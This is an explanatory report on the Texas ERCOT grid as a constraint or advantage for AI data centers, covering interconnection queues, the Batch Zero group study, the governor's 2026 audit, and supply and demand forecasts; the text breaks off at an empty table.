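# Is the Texas Power Grid an Advantage or a Constraint for US AI Computing? What Outside Analyses Find

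## What sets the Texas grid apart, and why does it attract AI developers?

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the electricity grid that serves about 90% of demand in Texas. The grid lies almost entirely within Texas and has few links to neighboring grids. Its main regulator is a state body, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT). Many companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) want to connect to the grid. By spring 2026, large customers had applied for nearly five times the existing grid's capacity, and data centers made up almost 90% of those applications.

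Those figures come from *The Texas Energy Reference Design*, by Arushi Sharma Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which called Texas "the top destination for AI-driven electricity demand". A few months earlier, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, had described the same grid as a bottleneck. It reported that developers in Texas were filing tens of gigawatts of data-center requests every month, while just over one gigawatt had been approved in a year, and concluded that "The grid is sold out" (reprinted by OODA Loop). ERCOT (2026), in its annual report, listed "rapid interconnection" among the state's strengths. Interconnection covers the studies, agreements and construction required before a power plant or a large customer can use the grid, and much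 of the disagreement arises because some analysts mean connecting power plants and others mean connecting large customers.

### Why data-center owners count months

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW, one million watts) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). A site that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that a 1 GW site draws as much electricity as around a million US homes. Demand on the whole ERCOT grid peaked at 85.5 GW in 2023 and has grown since. DiGangi (2026) reported in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* that weekly average peak loads stayed above a record from 2023 for six weeks from late July 2026.

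Frontier training clusters, the groups of chips used to train the most capable AI models, now need power on that scale. In May 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's database was a data center at New Carlisle used by Amazon and Anthropic. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI put it at 1.1 GW and $35 billion. That capacity is equivalent to more than 1% of ERCOT's 2023 peak. Campos and Cottier, in work listed under Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, found that the record for power capacity in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Extrapolating from that trend, the record would be about 1.8 GW by December 2026 if the trend held.

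Epoch AI's *AI data centers* identifies SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data center in November 2026. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 GW in operation in April, so Texas's "top destination" label rests more on where developers want to build than on where the largest data centers already operate.

Owners of such sites care more about when power arrives than about its price. At an assumed $50 per MWh, a 1.1 GW site running at full power would spend about $480 million a year on electricity. If its owner writes off the $35 billion over five years, also an assumption, the site costs about $580 million a month whether or not it runs. An idle month would then cost more than a year of electricity. In practice, an owner who expects a delay can order the chips later and avoid part of that loss.

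Falling behind competitors is harder to avoid. The record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, so a site planned to match the world's largest will have half the new leader's power if it opens ten months late. Epoch AI notes that larger individual sites make it easier to train more capable models. Developers also sell access to the models they train, and Latitude Media's podcast interview with Eliahou Ontiveros, *Inside the AI power wars*, discussed why power "has effectively become revenue for frontier labs". The research firm Cleanview found that data-center developers were buying inefficient generators, some mounted on trucks, because these were available soonest.

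Construction is seldom the slowest step in opening a data center. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. If the grid connection takes longer than that, it determines when the data center can open.

### A separate grid and an energy-only market

The continental United States has three main grids: one in the east, one in the west, and ERCOT in Texas. The generators within each grid run in step. ERCOT connects to its neighbors only through a few direct-current ties, which carry limited power and don't bring the grids into step. Texas must therefore generate nearly all the electricity it uses at any moment.

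This isolation limits federal regulation of ERCOT. The Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over wholesale sales and transmission of electricity "in interstate commerce". Power that never leaves ERCOT does not enter interstate commerce, as the lawyer RJ Colwell (2026) explains in *Texas And ERCOT*. So a company that sells power to a data center operator inside ERCOT doesn't need FERC's permission to charge market rates. In June 2026 FERC ordered the country's six other regional grid operators to explain how they would secure enough generation for large customers. GridLab's announcement of *The Texas Flex* notes that ERCOT, which is outside FERC's jurisdiction, received no such order.

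Colwell, whose firm advises energy companies, calls this a structural advantage that has grown with each new federal rule, and describes it as "complete avoidance" of FERC's jurisdiction over sales, transmission and interconnection. Rhodes and Weber (2026), in *The Texas Flex*, more cautiously write "largely". ERCOT must still meet the reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and FERC approves, and it is subject to some other limited federal oversight. State rules cover much of what federal rules do not, and Colwell warns developers that Texas has been adding to them since 2025.

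*The Texas Flex*, published in July 2026, is the main recent account of how the Texas system works. Joshua Rhodes and Michael Weber of the firm IdeaSmiths wrote it; Rhodes is also a research scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. Its publisher, GridLab, is a non-profit that describes itself as non-partisan but takes a position in the debate. GridLab calls the Texas approach "a proven blueprint" for other regions, and in *Flex and Invest* it launched an initiative to make interconnection faster and more flexible across the country.

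The Texas market also pays power plants differently from most others. It is an energy-only market, so plants earn money by selling electricity and related services, such as standing ready to raise output at short notice, and receive no separate payment for being available. PJM, which runs the largest US wholesale market across 13 states, does make these capacity payments, and its auction for 2025/26 cost consumers $14.7 billion, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*.

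ERCOT instead relies on high prices when supply is short. Prices can rise to $5,000 per MWh, and a pricing rule adds to the real-time price as spare generation runs down. Rhodes and Weber note that investors can also use the pattern of high prices to decide what to build, since many short spikes favor batteries, while long stretches favor plants that can run for days. In R Street Institute's *Will ERCOT’s streamlined connect-and-manage approach work for other markets?*, Beth Garza, who formerly led the firm that monitors ERCOT's market, described "a sort of leap of faith" that competition would produce enough power. Texas legislators seem to share some of that doubt, since they have ordered a new paid reserve service for plants that can run for long periods.

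The lack of capacity payments also helps plants connect faster. An operator that pays a plant for its capacity needs to know that the plant's output can reach customers in the worst hour of the year, so it studies the lines under stress and requires upgrades where they fall short. ERCOT doesn't pay for capacity, so it can connect a plant without that guarantee.

### Connect and manage

ERCOT adds power plants through a method called "connect and manage". After a developer files a request, a screening study gives a first indication of what the project would require of the grid. A full study then identifies the local equipment needed to connect the plant safely. The plant's owner and the local transmission company sign an interconnection agreement, obtain permits and build that equipment, and the plant begins to operate. Upgrades to more distant lines can come later or not at all.

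The "manage" part begins once the plant is running. Every five minutes, ERCOT's dispatch software calculates the cheapest combination of plants that will meet demand without overloading a line. If a line is about to exceed its limit, the software lowers the output of plants that add to the flow on it, which is called curtailment. It then raises the output of plants elsewhere. Prices on the two sides of the full line diverge, and the size of the difference helps planners see where a new line would be worth building.

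Most other US grids use an approach that Rhodes and Weber call "invest and connect". Operators there usually study new plants in clusters, to find out which upgrades across the wider network would let every plant deliver its full output under stress. Developers often withdraw when they see their share of the bill, and each withdrawal can force the operator to study the rest of the cluster again. Those who stay must wait for the network upgrades as well as the local equipment. Rhodes and Weber give typical durations for both approaches, based on data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory:

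| Stage | ERCOT | Other regional grids |
|---|---|---|
| Request to signed agreement | 20–22 months | 38–50 months |
| Agreement to operation | 30–35 months | 22–65 months, sometimes over 8 years |
| Sum of the typical ranges | 50–57 months | 60–115 months |

ERCOT's lead is clearest in the time before a project reaches an interconnection agreement. After that, the ranges overlap, and a quick project elsewhere can finish sooner than a typical one in Texas. Other estimates of total connection time differ somewhat. *Powering New Loads and Lowering Electricity Costs with Connect-and-Manage Interconnection*, by the energy research group RMI, puts the ERCOT average at four years, and the Senate committee estimates that Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country.

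The laboratory's own analysis, *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain the lead by comparing requests that developers had filed since 2010. ERCOT took about 23 months on average to reach an agreement. Other regions took about 36 months for plants that wanted guaranteed delivery and about 35 months for plants that accepted delivery only when the lines had room, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting curtailment therefore saves little time by itself. According to RMI, this is because many operators, unlike ERCOT, put both kinds of applicant through much the same studies and charge them similar upgrade costs.

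Texas may be getting slower at connecting new projects to its grid. In a 2024 scorecard, the industry association Advanced Energy United gave ERCOT an A for its interconnection results and reported that projects could begin operating about a year after signing an agreement. Rhodes and Weber now put the typical time for that stage at 30 to 35 months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since "could" may describe a good case, but the gap is wide. For batteries, ESS News' *ERCOT BESS interconnection applications drop 50% in H2 2025* (2026) cites data from the research firm Modo Energy showing that waits now exceed four years.

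Texas is still adding a lot of generation. ERCOT added about 14 GW in 2024 and 14.7 GW in 2025, and the 2025 figure equals roughly 17% of the grid's 2023 peak demand. The Senate committee, which is promoting a bill to spread the approach, counts about 43 GW of new generation in Texas between 2020 and 2024, compared with 18 GW in PJM, a grid twice the size. These totals count each plant's maximum output. Solar farms and batteries dominate the projects now waiting to connect, and neither can supply a data center around the clock by itself. Projects in the queue may also never be built. Only 22% of the capacity proposed in ERCOT between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024, though Rand and colleagues found no region that did better.

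Connecting plants this quickly has so far caused only modest losses. In 2025, full transmission lines forced ERCOT to curtail about 4.7% of wind generation and 5.7% of solar generation. Plant owners bear these losses and must account for them when choosing a site. But as Garza points out, electricity customers pay most of the cost of the wider network through transmission charges. This is part of what makes Texas cheap and quick for power plants.

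### Plants and data centers connect differently

All of this evidence concerns the supply of power. A large load, which is a single site that requests a lot of electricity (the main Texas rules start at 75 MW), presents ERCOT with a different problem. When a transmission line reaches its limit, ERCOT can turn down a wind farm and call on another plant without customers noticing. If it turns down a data center, the computing stops unless the site has its own generators or can move the work elsewhere. Most data-center developers have therefore sought firm power, which they may draw at any hour except during emergencies.

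ERCOT's planners also treat power plants and customers differently. Rhodes and Weber explain that the planners aim to give every customer reliable power at all hours, whatever its source, but do not promise any particular plant a clear path to market. For a customer that wants a gigawatt, this can require new lines before full service begins. A data center in Texas can therefore face much the same wait for upgrades that the state spares its power plants.

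New plants help data centers indirectly by adding to the supply that all customers share. But Rhodes and Weber, who admire the Texas system, write that it "remains to be seen" whether its success with plants will carry over to large loads. Early signs are mixed. Sharma Frank reported that the projects in Batch Zero, ERCOT's first study of many large loads as one group, would receive no firm power before 2028, and that many would wait until 2033 for their full request. In August 2026 the state paused new data-center connections while ERCOT carried out an audit for the governor, as Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.

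## How quickly can a new AI data center get grid power in Texas?

The wait for grid power in Texas depends mostly on how far a project had got through ERCOT's studies by July 2026. In August, ERCOT (2026) told the PUCT that 17 data centers and cryptocurrency sites had completed every study and needed only ERCOT's permission to switch on. Projects at an earlier stage must wait for ERCOT to divide the available transmission capacity among them. Developers who have not yet applied must join a later group, which opens to applications in summer 2027.

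### A queue five times the grid's peak demand

ERCOT's queue of large loads grew more than sevenfold in 20 months. The Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, a Harvard comparison of Texas and Virginia, reports about 63 GW in the queue at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in late 2025. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*, a paper for ERCOT's board (Billo, 2026), reports about 410 GW by the end of March 2026, after 198 new requests in three months. In August, Governor Greg Abbott put the total at 474 GW. Data centers accounted for roughly three-quarters of the requests in late 2025 and about 90% by mid-2026.

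Most of these projects will never open. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the 445.8 GW in ERCOT's April 2026 report by stage:

| Stage | Demand (GW) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to connect, not yet running | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

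Requesting grid power costs little compared with building a data center, so developers can apply to several utilities for one planned data center, compare the answers, and build in one place at most. The Belfer Center calls the extra applications "phantom" requests, and they make it hard for planners to tell how much demand is real.

Estimates of real demand vary widely. Utility Dive reported that the energy research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) expects about 8.25 GW of additional data-center capacity in ERCOT through 2030. That is less than 2% of the August queue. BNEF said it could raise the forecast significantly if ERCOT's new study process went as planned. One utility, AEP Texas, has contracts for 41 GW of new demand by 2030, mostly from data centers. Either BNEF's forecast is far too low or many customers with signed contracts will also open late, open smaller sites or not open at all.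 AEP says the timing depends on available resources.

### How one study invalidated another

Until July 2026, ERCOT studied large loads one at a time. Suppose one part of the grid has room for another 600 MW. Project A asks for 400 MW, and its study finds that the existing lines are sufficient. Project B then asks for 400 MW nearby. If B is ready to connect first, only 200 MW remains for A, and A's study is now wrong. A new study may find that A needs another transmission line, and the plans for that line would then change the study results for a third project.

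ERCOT (2026) says it abandoned individual studies because each new project could invalidate the studies of projects that were further along, which led to costly restudies and delays. According to Sharma Frank's CSIS analysis, a developer could invest billions of dollars and then learn, from the last study before its project switched on, that the grid needed major changes and the project needed a complete restudy.

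The number of applicants made this much worse. ERCOT had designed its rules for 40 to 50 large loads at a time but received 225 new requests in one year, according to *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*, a summary by the law firm Lloyd Gosselink. It then received almost as many in the first quarter of 2026.

### Senate Bill 6 and Batch Zero

Texas lawmakers passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to create common rules for large loads. The law directs the PUCT to set interconnection standards, lets it charge study fees up front, and requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests. Large customers must be able to reduce their consumption in a grid emergency. They must also pay a reasonable share of the cost of connecting to the grid, although the Belfer Center found that utilities and data-center companies disagreed about what "reasonable" meant.

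In spring 2026 the PUCT was considering a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, followed by a nonrefundable fee of the same size. Developers who withdrew or reduced their projects could forfeit about 80% of their posted security. For a 1,000 MW campus, the deposit and fee would total $100 million. That could deter a speculator who holds little more than an option on land, but it is only about 0.3% of the cost of a frontier campus, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per gigawatt at New Carlisle.

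The PUCT approved Batch Zero on June 18, 2026, which made ERCOT the first US regional operator to study large customers as a group. Developers had until July 10 to submit their earlier grid studies and a computer model of how the site would behave electrically. Depending on how a project qualified, its developer might also have to attest that it had ordered equipment with long delivery times, signed a contractor and confirmed who would use the site. ERCOT accepted only about 18% of the first 290 computer models on first review, and developers have 24 days to correct a faulty one.

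ERCOT then sorts the projects. A "base load" keeps the capacity that earlier studies gave it, while a "studied load" receives whatever the group study finds the grid can support. All other projects must wait for a later group. In a presentation to state legislators, Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave preliminary totals from late July:

| Preliminary status | Projects | Demand (GW) |
|---|---|---|
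| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Not eligible | 362 | 294 |

The entry rules removed more than half of the proposed demand, but the remaining load of roughly 205 GW was still about 2.4 times the grid's 2023 peak demand.

In the group study, ERCOT adds the eligible projects to a model of the grid for each year from 2028 to 2032. According to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026), the study will test the grid at the summer peak, during hours without solar power, and at the fall peak, when some equipment is out for maintenance. The study identifies which lines would overload and which upgrades would prevent the overloads.

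Each project then receives an allocation of firm power, in megawatts, for each of those years. A project may get its full request, part of it, or nothing until a later group. In the design Sharma Frank described, ERCOT divides firm power among the projects pro rata, so a speculative project would leave less for serious projects nearby.

Developers see their allocations and costs before they commit. The original timetable gave them until June 2027 to post financial security and prove they control their sites. ERCOT then refines its results for the remaining projects, and in fall 2027 it publishes a final transmission plan with the upgrades those projects need.

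Withdrawals could disrupt this process, as they disrupt cluster studies of power plants in other regions. ERCOT has tried to reduce that risk by asking developers for evidence when they enter and money before the final plan. But the group totals 205 GW, and far less than that is likely to open. Many developers will probably withdraw when they see their allocations, and it is unclear how much of the study will remain valid.

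### What a partial allocation means for a campus

Sharma Frank puts firm power for Batch Zero at 2028 at the earliest, and 2033 for many full requests, based on ERCOT information from spring 2026. The 2028 date best fits studied loads, but ERCOT's August papers list up to 23 large loads, totaling about 8.8 GW, that could qualify as base loads and connect in the first half of 2027.

*Large Load Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that when the queue passed 200 GW in late 2025, 80 of its projects were for more than 1 GW each, and most developers in the queue aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028.

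Sharma Frank also warns of a "misfit" between the power on offer and the power a site can use. If the allocation is too small to run even one building, the site may be unable to open on grid power at all. An invented example shows how this could happen. A developer plans a 1,000 MW campus of four buildings, each of which needs 250 MW to operate. The first building will be ready at the start of 2028, and ERCOT offers firm power on the following schedule:

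| Year | Firm power (MW) | Buildings that can run |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100 | 0 |
| 2029 | 200 | 0 |
| 2030 | 400 | 1 |
| 2031 | 600 | 2 |
| 2032 | 800 | 3 |
| 2033 | 1,000 | 4 |

The campus is allocated grid power from 2028 but can't open until 2030. Even then, 150 MW of its allocation goes unused because the second building needs 250 MW. If the developer had already filled the first building with chips, the two idle years would cost about $3.2 billion, based on the five-year write-off and the New Carlisle price from the previous section.

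A developer who knows the schedule in advance can avoid much of that loss by ordering chips later, designing smaller buildings or choosing another site. This is an advantage of Batch Zero over the old process, in which developers could get bad news after they had spent the money. Developers can also ask to connect sooner if they generate some of their own power or let ERCOT reduce their consumption when local lines are full.

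### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, four days before ERCOT was due to classify the Batch Zero projects, Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the queue. Utility Dive reported that his letter told ERCOT and the PUCT to find out how much power each project would generate for itself, where it would get its water and what public subsidies it would receive. They were to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order was not a moratorium on data-center development. Companies could keep building, but ERCOT stopped approving new connections for data centers and cryptocurrency sites of 75 MW or more.

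The pause immediately affected the 17 sites that had finished their studies, whose combined demand would grow to about 6.6 GW over five years. Sites between 25 and 75 MW could still connect, although ERCOT would ask them too about their effects on local communities. In September, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Natalie Weber, 2026) reported the size of the combined survey.

BNEF estimated that the order put 49.8 GW of projects at risk of delay, or about 20% of the US data-center pipeline. The immediate damage is smaller than that, because more than 70% of the roughly 50 GW of Texas projects that BNEF tracks are at an early stage. A project that expects power in 2030 may lose little from a few months' pause in 2026.

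BNEF's estimates of lost revenue appear to rest on a much smaller amount of capacity. It expected only about 1.2 GW of data centers to open in ERCOT between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. It assumed that 60% of the delayed capacity was for AI and that AI computing can earn $1.76 billion per gigawatt per month. On those assumptions, delaying all 1.2 GW would cost about $1.3 billion a month in AI revenue, and BNEF's estimated loss of $8 billion by early 2027 would represent a little over six months of delay. Sonal Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reported an upper figure of $15 billion. A seven-month delay would cost about that much if all 1.2 GW were for AI, though BNEF may have assumed a longer delay.

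ERCOT planned a shorter pause. If it ended in mid-December, after four and a half months, the lost revenue would be less than $6 billion under the same 60% assumption, even if the pause had delayed all 1.2 GW from the first day. These figures are revenue, not profit, and some AI companies could have moved their work to other sites.

#### Could the audit help serious projects?

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, responded to the order by urging regulators to move quickly and "distinguish between speculative projects and serious, committed investors". Some developers, including Skybox Datacenters and Mara, publicly committed to Abbott's standards, according to Patel's *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (2026).

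Batch Zero's design gives their argument some support. Each project that ERCOT disqualifies leaves more transmission capacity for the others and may remove the need for an upgrade. ERCOT can also ask for evidence that separates real projects from speculative ones, including purchase orders, construction contracts and proof of a customer. It planned to inspect some of the sites due to connect before April 2027.

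But asking developers about water and tax breaks does little to show whether they will build. ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reported that ERCOT had planned to audit several proposals before Abbott intervened. Serious projects might therefore have gained much of the benefit anyway. The delay fell hardest on sites that had already passed every other test. Regulators and industry experts warned that the state's delays to major projects could lead to rolling blackouts and hold back other industries that need power, according to Cobler's *Industry warns of blackouts, economic woes if Texas overreacts* (2026).

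#### The timetable in early December 2026

ERCOT continued part of the process during the audit. On September 3 it sent utilities provisional decisions on which projects Batch Zero would include (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). Projects can still lose their places if they fail the audit or don't correct their models. State environmental regulators resumed reviewing data-center permits by mid-November, but those permits are separate from permission to use the grid (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026).

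| Step | Original date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classify projects | August 7, 2026 | Provisional decisions sent; final ones await the audit |
| File audit report | None | Due December 10, a week before a PUCT meeting |
| Allocate yearly power | April 9, 2027 | ERCOT expects to miss this date |
| Developers commit | June 2027 | Depends on the allocations |
| Final transmission plan | Fall 2027 | Depends on the commitments |

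Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the PUCT in August that the study would not be ready by April 9 and that ERCOT was still working on a new date, Utility Dive (2026) reported. The Texas legislature also meets in 2027 and could change the rules again. ERCOT drew up its timetable before the audit, so the 2028 start for firm power now looks optimistic for many studied loads.

### How Texas compares with Virginia

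Virginia leads the country in data-center development, ahead of Texas, and belongs to the much larger PJM grid. According to the Belfer Center's paper, high-voltage transmission upgrades often take 7 to 10 years, compared with two years or less for the data center itself, a gap relevant to both states.

By that standard, a Texas project that entered Batch Zero in July 2026 and received its full allocation in 2028 would wait about as long as construction takes. Another project in the same study that had to wait until 2033 for its full request would wait about seven years, roughly the time a new high-voltage line takes.

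The Belfer Center describes interconnection in Texas as "relatively fast", but it attributes the speed to "connect and manage", an approach that applies to power plants rather than data centers. The paper does not estimate how long a data center waits in Virginia, so it can't establish that Texas is faster for AI developers. It does show that Virginia depends heavily on slow upgrades. Northern Virginia has about 4.9 GW of data centers in operation and more than 5 GW planned. The state already imports about a third of its electricity, and importing more would require more long-distance lines. PJM's spare generation is also shrinking, and its reserve margin could fall from 23% in 2023 to 5% in 2030 if companies build only a small share of the planned power plants.

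Virginia discourages inflated requests differently. From early 2027, the utility Dominion will require customers of 25 MW or more to sign 14-year contracts with minimum payments. A 1,000 MW campus that used only 100 MW in its first year would still pay for 600 MW of generation capacity and 850 MW of transmission and distribution. Texas relies more on proof of readiness at the start, which may suit a developer who is certain to build but expects to grow slowly.

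Texas can change its rules more easily because ERCOT serves a single state, while PJM has to reconcile the interests of 13. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 while several data-center bills stalled in Virginia. PJM proposed mandatory curtailment for large new customers, then dropped the idea in October 2025 after widespread opposition. But centralized authority also makes it easier to stop projects. Abbott's letter led ERCOT to halt large data-center connections across its entire grid on the day it arrived. In Virginia, the board of Loudoun County voted in September 2026 to pause new data-center applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*, but that vote covered only one county.

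## Can Texas supply and carry enough power, and keep the grid stable?

Texas has power to spare on hot afternoons, when its solar farms produce the most. The risk of shortage comes after sunset in summer and on freezing mornings, and it will grow as data centers add demand that continues through the night. How soon it becomes serious depends mainly on how many of the proposed data centers open.

### How much power will Texas need?

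Demand on the ERCOT grid reached a record 91.3 GW on July 22, 2026, about 7% above the 2023 record, as Cobler reported in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (2026). ERCOT had more than 20 GW to spare and didn't need to ask customers to save power.

Forecasts for the next few years differ far more than the weather could explain:

| Forecast | Year | Peak demand (GW) |
|---|---|---|
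| Ascend Analytics, an energy consultancy | 2030 | 120 |
| ERCOT's adjusted forecast | 2030 | 138 |
| ERCOT's forecast for planning power lines | 2031 | 159 |
| Utilities' figures, taken whole | 2031 | 218 |
| ERCOT's forecast to state senators, July 2026 | 2032 | 175 |

Most of the difference comes from new large customers. Texas RE (2026), which monitors the grid's reliability for NERC, lists about 48 GW of new loads in the 138 GW forecast. Without them, the 2030 peak would be about 90 GW, slightly below the grid's existing record. The forecast has the rest of demand growing by less than 1 GW a year, which may be too low. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the PUCT, told the senators that Texas was growing "beyond data centers significantly".

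About 60% of those 48 GW come from "officer letters", in which a utility executive attests that a customer plans to come, and the rest from contracts. State law requires ERCOT to include these loads in its transmission planning. According to ERCOT's *Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025), planners counted 55.4% of the demand in each letter, based on past projects, and then only 49.8% of that for data centers. A 100 MW data center therefore entered the study as 27.6 MW. These discounts lowered the projected 2031 peak from 218 GW to 159 GW.

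The discounted forecasts may still be high. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE) cites an April 2025 ERCOT forecast that data centers will grow from 8.2 GW to 37.9 GW by 2030, an increase of almost 30 GW. BNEF expected about 8 GW of growth. Using BNEF's growth figure in ERCOT's adjusted forecast, with no other changes, would lower the 2030 peak to about 117 GW, close to the 120 GW that Ascend predicts, according to DiGangi.

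Ascend also expects a shortage of power plants to hold demand down. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports Ascend's estimate that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection will have no matching generation by 2030. Many of those projects were never likely to open. The estimate also points to a problem with reading any of these forecasts as a prediction of blackouts, because a data center that can't get power opens late or somewhere else, and the forecast demand doesn't appear.

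### Headroom and accredited capacity

To judge whether a grid has room for another large customer, planners calculate its headroom:

headroom = accredited capacity − peak demand − required reserves

Accredited capacity is the part of each plant's maximum output that planners count on when supply is tight. One common measure is effective load carrying capability (ELCC), which is how much more demand a grid can serve with the plant than without it, at the same level of reliability. A gas plant's accredited capacity is a little below its maximum output because the plant sometimes breaks down, while a solar farm's can be near zero if the tightest hour comes after dark.

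Suppose a small grid has 10 GW of gas plants and 5 GW of solar panels. Planners count on 9 GW from the gas plants. The solar panels produce 70% of their maximum at 5 p.m. and nothing at 9 p.m.

| | 5 p.m. (GW) | 9 p.m. (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 9 | 9 |
| Solar | 3.5 | 0 |
| Demand | 10 | 9 |
| Required reserves | 1 | 1 |
| **Headroom** | **1.5** | **−1** |
| Headroom with 2 GW more solar | 2.9 | −1 |

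Demand is highest at 5 p.m., but the shortage comes at 9 p.m., and new solar panels do not reduce it. ERCOT therefore also forecasts "net" peak load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. According to ERCOT (2025), gas, coal, nuclear and batteries must cover this remainder, which is hardest to do on summer evenings and winter mornings.

Batteries can move solar power into the evening, but each one added provides less capacity that planners can count on than the last. In the example, suppose the 1 GW shortage lasts from 7 p.m. to 11 p.m. A 1 GW battery that can run for four hours covers it, so planners can count the battery as 1 GW. Now suppose a 1 GW data center connects and runs all night. If the gas plants have no spare capacity until sunrise at 7 a.m., the data center needs 12 gigawatt-hours of stored energy. Each battery holds 4 gigawatt-hours, so serving the data center takes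 three more, and each of those counts as only a third of a gigawatt.

Texas power prices already reflect the falling value of afternoon solar. Between late 2020 and September 2025, record solar output in ERCOT rose from 4 GW to 29.8 GW. Over roughly the same years, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the day's most expensive hour, according to *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), an essay in Works in Progress, a magazine about technology and progress.

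Data centers make the evening problem worse because they use about as much power at night as in the afternoon. In Texas RE's figures, demand at 9 p.m. rises from 91 GW in summer 2027, or 88% of the daily peak, to 126 GW in summer 2030, or 91% of the peak. ERCOT expects 8.8 GW of new gas plants by the end of 2029, and the batteries in its pipeline would add about 20 GW between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Together these fall short of the 35 GW increase, even if every battery ran at full output at once. Wind farms, later batteries and spare capacity on today's grid could fill some of the gap.

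It is probably too late for a large wave of new gas plants to help before 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) found in *US Grid Constraints* that the wait for a gas turbine had grown from about 18 months to three or four years. They put the full time to develop a plant at four years or more. Texas has offered public money through the Texas Energy Fund, and Billo told ERCOT's board that 18 projects totaling just over 7 GW were moving through interconnection by March 2026. Only two had permission to start feeding power into the grid.

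### Why the supply studies seem to disagree

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculate that US headroom, the accredited capacity left after subtracting demand and reserves, is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. They track 40,000 power plants and other generating assets, estimate the accredited capacity of each, and calculate headroom region by region. They expect the country to add about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by 2030, and data-center construction to grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030.

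This is a national result, and the freely available part of the analysis gives no headroom figure for Texas. Its worked example is PJM, which bought about 6.5 GW less accredited capacity than it needed for 2027/28. ERCOT has no capacity auction or central system for accrediting plants, so an analyst has to estimate how much capacity to credit to each plant, and the result is sensitive to those estimates. In some crowded parts of the Texas grid, planners now give new solar farms no credit when they calculate how much firm capacity an area needs.

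RAND, a nonprofit research institute, estimated new power supply nationwide. According to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026), RAND began with plans for about 300 GW of new generation by 2030, then allowed for failed projects, plant closures and the reliability of each source. That left 82 GW, of which 33 GW would come from plants on the grid and 49 GW from plants on customers' own sites. RAND found most of the *planned* grid-connected capacity in ERCOT, while closures could leave other regions with little or no growth.

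That makes Texas look better than other regions, but it doesn't show how much of the 33 GW Texas would get. Much of the Texas pipeline is solar and batteries, whose totals shrink the most when an analyst converts maximum output into dependable capacity. Homes and factories will also need some of the 82 GW, so not all of it would be available for AI.

NERC assesses Texas separately, and its outlook for summer 2026 is better than its five-year outlook. It found that every region had enough power for that summer under normal conditions, Energy Central reported. But in January 2026 it placed ERCOT among the regions at high risk over the next five years. A region is at high risk if it misses its official reserve target or if expected outages exceed limits roughly equal to one day in ten years, according to Power Magazine.

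The two findings apply to different years. Utility Dive reported that NERC's risk measures for ERCOT in 2026 and 2027 had improved since NERC's previous long-term assessment, but load growth continued. OK Energy Today's *Electric generation ability "worsening" in the U.S. according to report* (2026) reports that the demand forecast behind the later risk includes 45 GW of new large loads by 2030. If data centers grow only as fast as BNEF expects, much of the high risk could disappear.

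Winter is the other reason for the mixed results. S&P Global reported that NERC expected ERCOT to have 36% more capacity than it needed for a normal peak of 68.1 GW in winter 2025–26, and put the chance of controlled outages at 1.8%. The Dallas Express' *Is Texas AI boom creating the next big power grid crisis* described another scenario from the same assessment, in which extreme cold raised demand to 85.3 GW and left ERCOT 14.9 GW short.

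The first figure implies about 93 GW of available capacity. The second implies roughly 70 GW, or slightly more if the shortfall includes reserves. Cold weather thus adds 17 GW to demand and removes more than 20 GW of supply, because plants and fuel systems can fail when people need the most heat. They failed this way during Winter Storm Uri in 2021, and millions of Texans lost power. ERCOT's links to other grids are too small to cover a gap of that size.

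| Study | Area | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
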